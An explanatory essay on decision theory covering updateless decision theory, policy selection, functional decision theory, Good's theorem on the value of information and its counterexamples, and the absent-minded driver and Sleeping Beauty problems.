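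A better objection is that UDT 1.0 need not fail. One can build an agent whose mathematical intuition leads it to believe, on input 1, that A leads to the prize and B to nothing, and on input 2, the reverse. This agent follows UDT 1.0 exactly and wins. The objection is correct, but whoever builds the agent has to work out the winning map from inputs to outputs first and then write it into the agent's beliefs. UDT 1.1 finds that map as part of the algorithm.

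The failure doesn't depend on ties, as an example in LessWrong's entry shows. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it ask for either $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to its having asked for $20 on the other face, whatever it asks for now. Asking for $20 is then worth 20*q* and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so an agent using UDT 1.0 asks for $10 whenever *q* is below one third. If it reasons this way on both faces, it asks for $10 on both, and its low estimate of *q* is correct. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares maps from coin faces to requests. It asks for $20 because asking for $20 on both faces pays $20 and no other map pays more than $10.

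Dai called his repair straightforward when every agent has the same program and preferences, but it may not work otherwise. A reader asked what would happen if Omega labelled the two players ♠ and ♣ and they ran different programs. Neither would know how the other represents the symbols or which it puts first, so they might break the tie in opposite ways. Dai suspected that logical connections alone would never be enough to produce a good and fair outcome among agents who differ, since they had not been enough for two copies of one agent.

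### Choosing a rule while still looking at the coin

UDT 1.1 departs from ordinary updating in two respects: the agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and it evaluates the rule without conditioning on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues separate these with what they call mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for the agent's act, D, and arrows showing what affects what. A mechanised graph adds a node for the decision rule that produces the act, which they write D̃. A predictor's forecast depends on the rule, so changing D̃ changes the forecast as well as the act. An updateless causal agent chooses the rule *d̃* that maximises

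E[U | do(D̃ = *d̃*)]

with no observation after the bar.

An agent could choose a rule while still conditioning on its observation. In the transparent-box problem, it would then compare rules given that the million dollars is there, and the rule of taking both boxes would come out $1,000 ahead, just as the act did. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule this way differs from choosing an act. They conclude that an agent must both choose a rule and ignore the observation to act as it would have wanted to precommit, so they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

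The same thing happens in the game with the $50 prize. An agent that knows the coin landed tails can list and compare all eight policies. Given tails, a policy that names the face correctly is worth $50 if it doesn't include paying and −$50 if it does. The agent therefore refuses to pay and expects $50, as the updater does. The agent that ignored the coin made the other half of the change. It stopped conditioning on the coin but kept looking for a single answer to give on both faces.

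### Does functional decision theory need the repair?

Choosing a policy by the prior does not settle how the rest of the world would respond to each policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as combining policy selection with the idea that an agent should reason as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Neither program observes anything before it acts, so being updateless makes no difference. A causal agent that assigns probability *p* to its twin cooperating expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that treats its twin's action as following from the output of their shared algorithm expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting,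 so it cooperates.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed some years after UDT, rests on the same two ideas. Its agent chooses how it would like all instances of its decision function to behave. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as an updateless version of CDT that replaces physical causation with a logical notion of causation. They see a serious gap in FDT, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would work out what would follow if an algorithm's output were different. They think an updateless version of EDT, which needs only correlations, would probably work just as well.

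Dai's theory is closer to EDT. LessWrong's entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's way of reasoning with causal graphs and wants one based on conditional probabilities under logical uncertainty instead. MacDermott and colleagues find the two theories hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, but they believe both are meant to capture the same notion of dependence.

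In its published form, FDT resembles UDT 1.0. The agent asks which output would be best for the observation it has received, and does not compare whole maps from observations to outputs. Critics who had long taken the UDT 1.1 repair for granted called this a step backwards. But Yudkowsky and Soares had said that they preferred a version that compares maps, and had left it out to keep the exposition simple. As far as they could tell, the difference mattered only in certain dilemmas involving several agents.

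The critics replied with a problem that has only one agent. You wake up in a room that is either red or blue and must press button A or button B. A predictor works out which button you would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and you get $100 if the two buttons differ. This is Dai's problem with a prediction in place of the second copy, and it defeats UDT 1.0 in the same way. The critics added that amnesia could replace the predictor. In that version, you wake in a red room one day and a blue one the next, remember nothing, and win if you press different buttons.

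A defender of the published theory accepted the example but made a narrower claim, that the repair matters only where winning requires something like several instances of the agent agreeing on a plan before any of them observes anything, even if some of those instances exist only in a predictor's calculations. On this view, much of what people had credited to policy selection comes from not updating, which fits the result from the causal graphs. The disagreement is smaller than it first appeared, since both sides would use maps to solve the two-room problem. Choosing a map instead of an output makes no difference in Counterfactual Mugging, because only the answer on tails affects anyone's payoff. An agent that looks for the best output on tails pays the $100, and so does one that looks for the best map.

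## When does true and free information make an agent worse off?

The agent that won Omega's $50 looked at the coin, named the face and still paid the $100. An agent that always updates cannot do this. If it knows that it would refuse to pay after seeing tails, its best option is not to look, even when the information is true and free.

True information that does harm is often called an information hazard, but the term has two senses. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses it for risks that arise when true information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause harm. The person who reads the sequence may not be harmed, since the likely victims are other people. This section uses the term more narrowly, for true information that lowers the expected payoff of the agent that receives it. Alice's glimpse of her own Low card is a hazard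 in this sense, though only to Alice. The pathogen's sequence is not a hazard to a terrorist who wants it.

An agent might be worse off because it has the information, because it acts on it, or because others know that the agent has it. We can usually tell which by changing one thing at a time. We can suppose that the agent has the information but acts as if it didn't, or that it learns the information in secret, and check whether the loss disappears.

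### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. The urn from earlier illustrates this. Without a draw, the agent declines the $6 ticket and gets $0. If it draws first, it buys the ticket after red, for an expected gain of $1.50, and declines after black. Red comes up half the time, so a free draw is worth 75 cents.

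The proof compares two sums. Let *a* range over the available acts and *e* over the possible observations. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every case, while an agent that looks first can pick a different act after each observation:

EU(choose now) = max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*)

EU(look first) = Σ P(*e*) · [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)]

After any given observation, the best act for that observation does at least as well as the act that is best in the first sum. Weighting each act's results by the probability of each observation and adding them up preserves this, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if some observation with positive probability would lead the agent to a better act.

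Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good made no great claim to originality. Leonard Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s in two manuscript pages that he never published.

The algebra is sound, so any counterexample has to break one of the assumptions behind it:

- Looking changes the agent's beliefs and nothing else that it cares about.
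- What an act pays after one observation does not depend on what the agent would have done after another.
- The agent does not treat its own act as evidence about the state of the world.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization and then choose the best act.
- The possible observations exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it has made.
- The agent maximises expected utility.

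The first of these is the easiest to break. In a film that Skyrms recalls, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a case in which the information affects only the agent's state of mind. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and someone offers you a free plot summary of the novel that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to you with the suspense and 2 without it, and the biography is worth 6. Without the summary you read the novel and get 10, whereas with it you read the biography and get 6.

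One of Schwarz's readers replied that reading a novel in suspense and reading it with the ending known are different acts, so the summary changes which options you have. If so, the theorem still holds because it doesn't cover this case, but the summary still leaves you worse off by 4. The harm comes from having the information, and policy selection cannot undo it because no rule about which book to pick up afterwards restores the suspense. If updateless agents are immune to information hazards, as some of their defenders claim, the immunity cannot extend to this kind.

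### When others respond to what the agent would do

Suppose Omega tosses its coin, covers it with a cup before anyone sees the result, and offers you the usual bargain, which you can accept or refuse. If you answer without looking, "yes" costs you $100 on tails and brings you $10,000 on heads, while "no" brings nothing either way. You may also lift the cup first for free, in which case Nesov's original terms apply.

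With the cup in place, this is an ordinary bet worth $4,950, and causal and evidential agents both take it. If either agent lifts the cup, it refuses to pay if the coin landed tails. Omega foresees this and pays nothing on heads, so an agent that looks gets $0 whichever way the coin landed. An updating agent would therefore pay any amount below $4,950 to make itself unable to lift the cup.

Good's second sum overstates the value of looking when Omega is watching. It counts $10,000 for saying yes on heads and $0 for saying no on tails, so looking appears to be worth ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $0 = $5,000. This adds the winnings of someone who would pay on tails to the savings of someone who wouldn't, and nobody can be both if Omega is watching. If you could look in secret, so that Omega took your answer for an uninformed one, you would average $5,000.

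The loss therefore occurs because you act on what you saw and Omega knows that you would. Policy selection removes the first cause. An agent that lifts the cup and pays on tails anyway still expects $4,950, so it has no reason to avoid looking at the coin.

In the card game, Alice could avoid the harm from updating by leaving her card face down. If Bob knows that she hasn't looked, he learns nothing from a hidden card and answers ½, so she loses 25 cents whatever the card is. If she looks and updates, she shows the card when it is Low, and her average loss over both cards is 50 cents. Looking is free, but it leaves her 25 cents worse off on average.

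Not looking at her card protects Alice only if Bob knows she hasn't looked. Suppose he wrongly thinks she has, and expects her to show a Low card. If she keeps the card hidden, he concludes that it is High and answers 1, and she loses a dollar. She would do better to reveal the card without looking at it first, for an average loss of 50 cents.

If Alice selects a policy, she can look at the card, hide it either way, and lose only 25 cents. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as being able to keep a secret. Her policy, too, protects her only if Bob knows it.

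Seeing inside the boxes can also cost an agent money in Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, causal and evidential agents who can see inside leave with $1,000, because they would take both boxes even if the second were full. An agent that would take only the second box when it saw that it was full leaves with $1,000,000.

Seeing through the glass costs an evidential agent $999,000, because it would otherwise have taken one box, but a causal agent loses nothing, because it would have taken both boxes anyway.

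An evidential agent that can foresee this will try not to find out. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes a version in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. The predictor has foreseen both your answer to this offer and your later choice of boxes. An evidential agent pays the dollar because it knows it would take both boxes whether it saw the opaque box full or empty. With a perfect predictor, it would pay anything up to $999,000.

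Schwarz uses a similar case against the proof itself. An agent is sure that he will take one box and decline to peek, so he is nearly sure that the million is there. Good's sum weights each observation by how likely the agent now thinks it is. By this sum, peeking is worth almost $1,001,000, since he will very probably see the million and then take both boxes. But the predictor would have left the box empty if he were going to peek, so the sum is wrong to value peeking using the probabilities of someone who isn't going to peek.

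An agent can't always avoid such information. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, treats the transparent boxes as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in a desert. A driver who can read her character will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. She can hardly fail to notice that she is in town, and an agent that updates on this has no selfish reason left to pay. The driver predicts this and leaves her in the desert. Because she can't avoid the information, she needs a policy of paying despite it.

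Being able to learn of a threat can also make an agent worse off. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can read the source code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. A program that updates on the news of the virus would pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. He doesn't threaten a program that would refuse, and presumably he wouldn't threaten one that he knew could not receive messages.

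Information can make an agent worse off even when the other party wants nothing from the agent. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist works out whether you would take a black box or a white box if you had no evidence favouring either, and puts $1 in the box you would take. Someone who has seen where the dollar went passes you a note naming the box, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is true. Without the note, you are certain to get the dollar. If you read it, you follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents. The note makes you worse off only because you act on it. If you could stick to the box you would have taken without it, you would still be certain to get the dollar.

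### When an agent treats news as control

Soares and Fallenstein describe another blackmail problem, now usually called XOR blackmail after the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In the most familiar version, your house has a 1 per cent chance of having termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether it has them. He sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has termites and you will refuse to pay, or it has none and you will pay. The letter explains all of this.

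An evidential agent that receives the letter pays. Given that it has the letter, paying means that there are no termites and it loses $1,000, while refusing means that there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. Yet nothing it does with the letter has any effect on the termites. Before the predictor has sent anything, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy on receiving the letter | If termites (1%) | If no termites (99%) | Expected loss |
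|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses $0 | $10,000 |

Paying costs $990 more on average and doesn't save any houses. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the agent is again a trading program, with a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The blackmailer demands $100 million, and a policy of paying adds $99.6 million to the program's expected loss.

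People's policy on paying determines who gets a letter. Of 10,000 payers, 9,900 receive one, compared with 100 of 10,000 refusers, and each group has 100 houses with termites. Someone defending the evidential agent could correctly point out that among people who hold a letter, all the payers have sound houses and all the refusers have termites, but this difference comes from who gets a letter, not from any effect of paying on termites.

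The harm comes from acting on the letter. A refuser who reads it learns that she has termites, but reading it doesn't make her any poorer. An evidential agent that knew it would act on the letter would pay up to $990 to have it destroyed unread, provided the predictor took this into account.

In XOR blackmail, policy selection removes the loss even for an agent that values acts as evidence, because under the prior termites are equally likely whether its policy is to pay or to refuse. A causal agent also avoids the loss, without being updateless. It updates on the letter but still refuses, because it sees that paying will not get rid of any termites. The loss comes from the combination of updating on the letter and then counting the act as further evidence.

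An agent that pays not to learn what is in Newcomb's box at least protects itself from a later choice it would regret. Isaacs and Levinstein designed this case so that an evidential agent would pay to manage its information without getting such protection. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether John will go free (heads) or be tortured (tails). While he waits, he sees a light in each of two rounds. On tails, each light is red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green. On heads, each is green with probability 0.9 and otherwise red. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees red.

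John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who does, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged himself, and then red means less. We can see the effect by counting red lights over the two rounds:

| | Average red lights on tails | Average red lights on heads | Share of red lights that fall on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
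| John never pays | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.900 |
| John pays on red | 1.89 | 0.29 | 0.867 |

An evidential agent in John's place pays, because learning that it is a payer lowers its probability of torture from 0.9 to about 0.867. But the coin has already landed, and payers are tortured exactly as often as everyone else. Under the prior, a policy of paying costs $1.09 on average and leaves the chance of torture at one half. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it to paying your migraine-prediction company to add false alarms so that each warning is less worrying.

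Their figures depend on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in, which is disputed. They avoid most of the dispute by varying the brightness of the lights, so that he never has the same experience twice. They also report a reply from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who would accuse a theory of behaving like an ostrich only if it recommended altering your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think all is well. Evidential decision theory does not recommend the pill. But Ahmed's reply concerns what to call the mistake, and John still loses a dollar for no benefit.

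John's case involves no predictor, and none of his later choices depend on what he learns about the coin. Seeing red harms him only by leading him to spend a dollar, so a policy of never paying removes the harm.

### When the agent may mishandle the evidence

Many teachers mark essays without looking at the names. A name is free information and may be relevant, since knowing a student's earlier work can help the teacher interpret an unclear paragraph. But a teacher who knows she might give the name too much weight has a good reason not to look.

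Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, makes this into a general argument. Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization. Without that certainty, the agent can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information, and Neth thinks there are good reasons to be uncertain. Skyrms had pointed out the same assumption with an example in which a villain is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you update on the opposite of whatever you observe.

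The urn shows how much doubt it takes. Suppose that with probability *r* the agent will get the evidence backwards, treating red as a sign of urn B and black as a sign of urn A. When this happens, it declines the ticket after red and buys it after black, where the ticket is really worth −$3.50. This gives it an average of −$1.75, compared with 75 cents when it updates correctly:

EU(look first) = 0.75(1 − *r*) − 1.75*r* = 0.75 − 2.5*r*

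Declining the ticket without a draw is worth $0, so the agent should refuse the free draw if *r* is above 0.3.

Here the loss comes from acting on the information, and policy selection helps in some cases. If the agent writes the rule "buy on red, decline on black" while it is thinking clearly, it only has to recognise a colour later, without working out any probabilities. But if it misjudges what red means when writing the rule, the rule will be wrong. A rule also doesn't help an agent that misreads the colour, or the compulsive loser Skyrms imagines, who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act.

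Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an agent that responds correctly to inexact evidence and still loses. A clock has a single hand and no markings, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance you can tell where it points to within one step. If it points at 53, you learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so your probability that the number is even rises from ½ to ⅔. If the hand points at an even number, a glance raises your probability of odd in the same way, so looking always moves you towards the wrong answer.

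Now someone offers you two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1. Before you look, each has an expected value of −10 cents, so you decline both. After you look, the losing bet seems to have an expected value of about 7 cents, so you buy it and lose 60 cents. You can work this out in advance, so you should not look.

The obvious objection is that you could work out where the hand is if you know that your evidence is "52, 53 or 54" and that you get this evidence only when the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that a glance doesn't tell you exactly what your evidence is, because a hand at 53 looks much like a hand at 52. They admit that this is controversial. But if "look before you leap, if looking is free" depends on a disputed theory of perception, it isn't the platitude people take it for. A policy can still limit your losses. Although you can't follow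 a rule that gives a different bet for each exact position, you can refuse to bet whatever you see.

Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample drops the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. Someone will draw one of 100 lottery tickets, and you face two separate choices:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
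| First choice, option B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, option C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, option D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C, because D pays a million for certain. No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both preferences. If you have both, free information can make you worse off when it tells you, before you choose, whether the number drawn is above 11. If the number is above 11, your options pay the same and the news is useless. If it isn't, A becomes identical to C and B to D, so you must rank A against B the same way as C against D. In at least one of the two choices, you would then be willing to take the option you had rejected, so you would rather not hear the news. The harm again comes from acting on the news, since you would lose nothing by listening if you kept to your original choice.

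Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's advice with a safer principle, Conditionality, on which you should make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. You choose among all maps from answers to acts, including constant maps, which prescribe the same act for every answer. The proof is almost trivial, because the constant maps reproduce all the choices you had before, and adding options can't lower the value of the best one. You don't need to learn the answer. For example, you could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is copper and another if it isn't, and never find out which bet it placed.

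This is very close to policy selection. With the coin under the cup, for example, the constant map "yes on heads, yes on tails" is still an option after you lift the cup, and is still worth $4,950. Good's advice fails when looking gives the agent new options but stops it from choosing the old ones.

### When others know what the agent knows

In some cases, whether the agent has looked matters more than anything it does afterwards. Schwarz describes a reliable predictor who has foreseen whether you will look out of the window to see if it is raining. She put $1 in a black box if she predicted that you would look, or $2 in a white box if she predicted that you wouldn't, and left the other box empty. The amounts don't depend on whether it is raining. When she is right, people who look can get at most $1, while those who don't can get $2.

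Once the agent has looked, no policy for choosing a box will recover the missing dollar. An agent that selects policies does well only if its policy includes not looking, so to prevent this kind of harm it has to avoid the information, as other agents do. A driver in a game of Chicken gains an advantage in a similar way when her opponent can see that she is wearing a blindfold.

Economists study such cases under the name "strategic ignorance". In 1971 Jack Hirshleifer showed that public news can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people can insure against it. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy exactly one of their two harvests, and that each is equally likely to lose. A harvest is worth $10,000, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the money they end up with. If they agree in advance to split whatever survives, each is certain of $5,000, which gives a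 utility of 70.7. But if they receive a free and accurate forecast of whose field will flood before they sign an agreement, the lucky farmer no longer wants to share. Each farmer's expected utility, measured before the forecast, then falls to ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

Suppose instead that only Ann sees the forecast and Ben doesn't know that she has. She signs if her own field will flood and refuses if it won't, which gives her an average of 85.4, more than she would get without the forecast. But if Ben finds out that she has seen it, he can infer from her willingness to sign that her field will flood. He then refuses, and they are both back at 50, which is worse for Ann than having no forecast.

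Policy selection can repair this if Ben also knows Ann's policy. If her policy is to sign whatever the forecast, he can't learn anything about the flood from her signature, so he signs too and they each get 70.7. When her own field is safe, she gives up $5,000 for insurance she knows she doesn't need, much as a payer gives Omega $100 on tails.

When the forecast is public, Ann's policy is not enough, because Ben can act on the news himself. If she always shares and he shares only when he needs help, she gets 70.7 when her field survives and 0 when it doesn't. Her average is 35.4, which is worse than the 50 she would get by refusing to share. She does better by sharing only with a neighbour who would have shared with her. Omega applies the same rule when the coin lands heads.

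## What should an agent do when it cannot tell where it is?

Alice and Ann each had information, a card and a forecast, that they did better not to act on. An agent may instead lack information, and its beliefs when it acts can then seem to count against the plan it made beforehand, even though no predictor is involved.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example, the absent-minded driver. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second takes him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

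A decision problem has imperfect recall if the agent loses information that it once had. The driver's case is an extreme form because he can't tell apart two points on the same journey. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. He only observes "I am at a junction", so his policy is a table with one row.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Neither policy ever takes him home. He does better by leaving it to chance, continuing with probability *p* at each junction:

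EU(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = ⅔. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability ⅔ at each junction, which has an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a fair coin at each junction. The driver has to randomise separately each time, because if he tossed one coin in the bar and did the same thing at both junctions, his average payoff would be between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that only an absentminded agent can gain from randomising at the moment of choice.

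### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing leads to the motel, worth 1, so he wants to exit. But if he is someone who exits, he can't have got past the first junction, so he must be there now, and exiting there is worth 0.

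Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. In 300 trips, a driver who continues with probability ⅔ stands at the first junction 300 times and at the second 200 times, so at any junction he gives probability 3/5 to its being the first. Now he reconsiders *p*, for this junction and any later one:

EU at a junction = 3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

This is highest at *p* = ⅓, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. But in the bar, he would have valued *p* = ⅓ at 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. A driver who switches to *p* = ⅓ at every junction lowers his average payoff from 4/3 to 1.

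He wouldn't settle at ⅓ either. If he continues only one time in three, he seldom reaches the second junction, so he should be more confident that he is at the first, and the same calculation now favours *p* = ½. Repeating it gives 5/12, and the values converge to 4/9. Continuing with probability 4/9, and so exiting with probability 5/9, is the only rule he would keep after redoing the calculation. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is about 1.19.

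People usually abandon a good plan because their tastes have changed or because they have learned something. Neither reason applies to the driver, who wants what he wanted before and always knew that he would reach a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two reasonable principles. The first is that a person should keep to the best plan unless his tastes or information change. The second is that he should always do what maximises expected utility given his present beliefs.

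### Taking the other choice as fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any inconsistency. They argued that a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there. The sum that produced ⅓ changes *p* at the later junction as well. He should instead treat his behaviour at the other junction as given, whether it lies ahead of him or behind. If he continues there with probability ⅔, his options now are:

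Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 6/5 + 2/5 = 8/5

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other plan strikes this balance:

| Chance of continuing at the other junction | Exit now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ⅓ | 1 | 2.5 |
| ⅔ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The driver wants to exit if he expects to continue with a probability above ⅔, and wants to continue if he expects a probability below it. He knows that he reasons the same way at both junctions, so ⅔ is the only probability he can settle on.

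Piccione and Rubinstein had given this calculation in their original article. They proved that a best plan always passes the test, but they doubted that an agent must reason this way. Their critics had said that controlling one's later choices would take a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) by asking what process convinces a driver that his choice now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is the same disagreement as the one between causal and evidential agents, with the other junction in place of Omega's prediction.

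In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) gave another reply, arguing that a properly stated problem gives each junction a separate decision point. The driver then becomes two agents with the same interests, either of whom may come first. Continuing with probability ⅔ is stable here too, but so is an arrangement in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues comes first and they get home, so the average payoff is 2. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the driver in the original problem can't achieve this because he can't tell which of the two agents he is.

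They also devised a test in which he really can control a later junction. A computer program chooses for him, and before it acts he may type Y to let it go ahead or N to replace it with one that continues with a different fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program follows the ⅔ plan and the replacement uses ⅓. Typing N lowers his expected payoff by ⅓ if he is at the first junction and raises it by 1 if he is at the second. With credences of 3/5 in the first and 2/5 in the second, he expects to gain 0.2 by typing N, so he types it.

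The calculation assumes that he typed Y if he has been asked before. But if he is someone who types N, the program asks him only once, at the first junction, where typing N lowers his expectation from 4/3 to 1. Comparing the two policies from the bar protects him from this loss, but taking his other choice as fixed does not, because he may wrongly assume that he typed Y.

### Counting junctions or counting trips

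The credence of 3/5 is open to dispute because it is a self-locating credence, meaning a degree of belief about where or when one is, and philosophers disagree about how to form these. Their usual example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be of heads when she wakes. "Thirders" argue that her credence should be ⅓ because a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" argue that it should stay at ½ because she always knew she would wake, so she has learned nothing.

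The driver's 3/5 probability of being at the first junction comes from counting junctions, as a thirder would. A halfer instead gives each complete trip the probability it had when the driver was in the bar, then divides that probability equally among the junctions on the trip. One trip in three ends at the first exit, and the rest reach both junctions, so the probability of being at the first is ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔. Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules and did not commit to either.

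Counting junctions can, oddly, change someone's probabilities when they have learned nothing new, even if they have no decision to make. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that exits with probability ½ at each of two junctions. Before setting out, the passenger gives probability ½ to leaving at the first. At a junction that might be either one, the passenger gives probability ⅔ to its being the first, and so only ⅓ to leaving at the first.

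The value the driver places on the trip also changes. In the bar he thinks 4/3 is a fair price for giving up the trip, but at a junction he values the trip at 8/5 and would refuse 4/3. Grove and Halpern, two contributors to the 1997 debate, noted that the halfer's rule avoids this change.

Neither rule is reliable without the right decision theory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe two pairings that work, drawing on earlier results by Briggs and by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A causal agent should count junctions, and an evidential agent should count trips. For the driver, the four possible combinations settle on these chances of continuing:

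| | Counts junctions | Counts trips |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Evidential agent | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

The evidential agent treats its choice of *p* as evidence of what it does at both junctions. If it counts trips, keeping the probabilities it had at the bar, it again maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² and gets ⅔. If it counts junctions, it gives double weight to every trip that passes through two of them. It then allows for the second junction twice, once in its credence and once in treating its choice as covering both junctions. A causal agent that counts trips makes the opposite mistake and never fully allows for the second junction.

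These mistakes barely reduce the driver's expected payoff, but they can be expensive in a bet. Suppose that Beauty, on each awakening, may take a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A causal halfer expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. On tails she accepts twice, so she loses 45 cents on average over the whole experiment. Piccione and Rubinstein used a bet with these stakes to warn against the halfer's rule. An evidential halfer would decline it, because she counts both losses on tails. If the prize for heads were $3, accepting would gain 50 cents on average, but an evidential thirder would decline because she would expect a loss (⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅓).

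The causal pairing has general support. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, found that when payoffs add up across awakenings, a causal thirder maximises the total judged in advance and a causal halfer sometimes does not. The evidential pairing needs more care, because Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant of the problem in which evidential agents accept a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. In the pairing that Tewolde and colleagues describe, an agent's choice is evidence only about other moments at which it has exactly the same information. The pairing's guarantee does not cover an evidential agent that draws wider conclusions from its choices.

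### Choosing without a credence

An updateless agent doesn't need either pairing. In the bar, it finds that 4*p* − 3*p*² is highest at *p* = ⅔, and at each junction it continues with that probability. If it forgets the answer, it can repeat the calculation on the road and get the same result, because the formula doesn't depend on where the agent is now. LessWrong's entry *Absent minded driver dilemma* notes that no Omega is predicting the driver, so the driver himself causes any trouble he has.

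Wei Dai brought the problem to LessWrong in a post titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, after the paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry. Many readers there already accepted the updateless answer, and Dai warned them against concluding that the economists were simply confused. Unless they understood how able people came to make such mistakes, he argued, they couldn't know that they weren't making similar ones.

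Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the trouble may arise because Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility requires a state of the world to be independent of the agent's act. Whether the driver is at the second junction depends on his act, because he gets there only if he continued at the first, and he uses the same rule at both. Choosing a policy in the bar avoids the difficulty, since that choice involves no uncertainty about his location.

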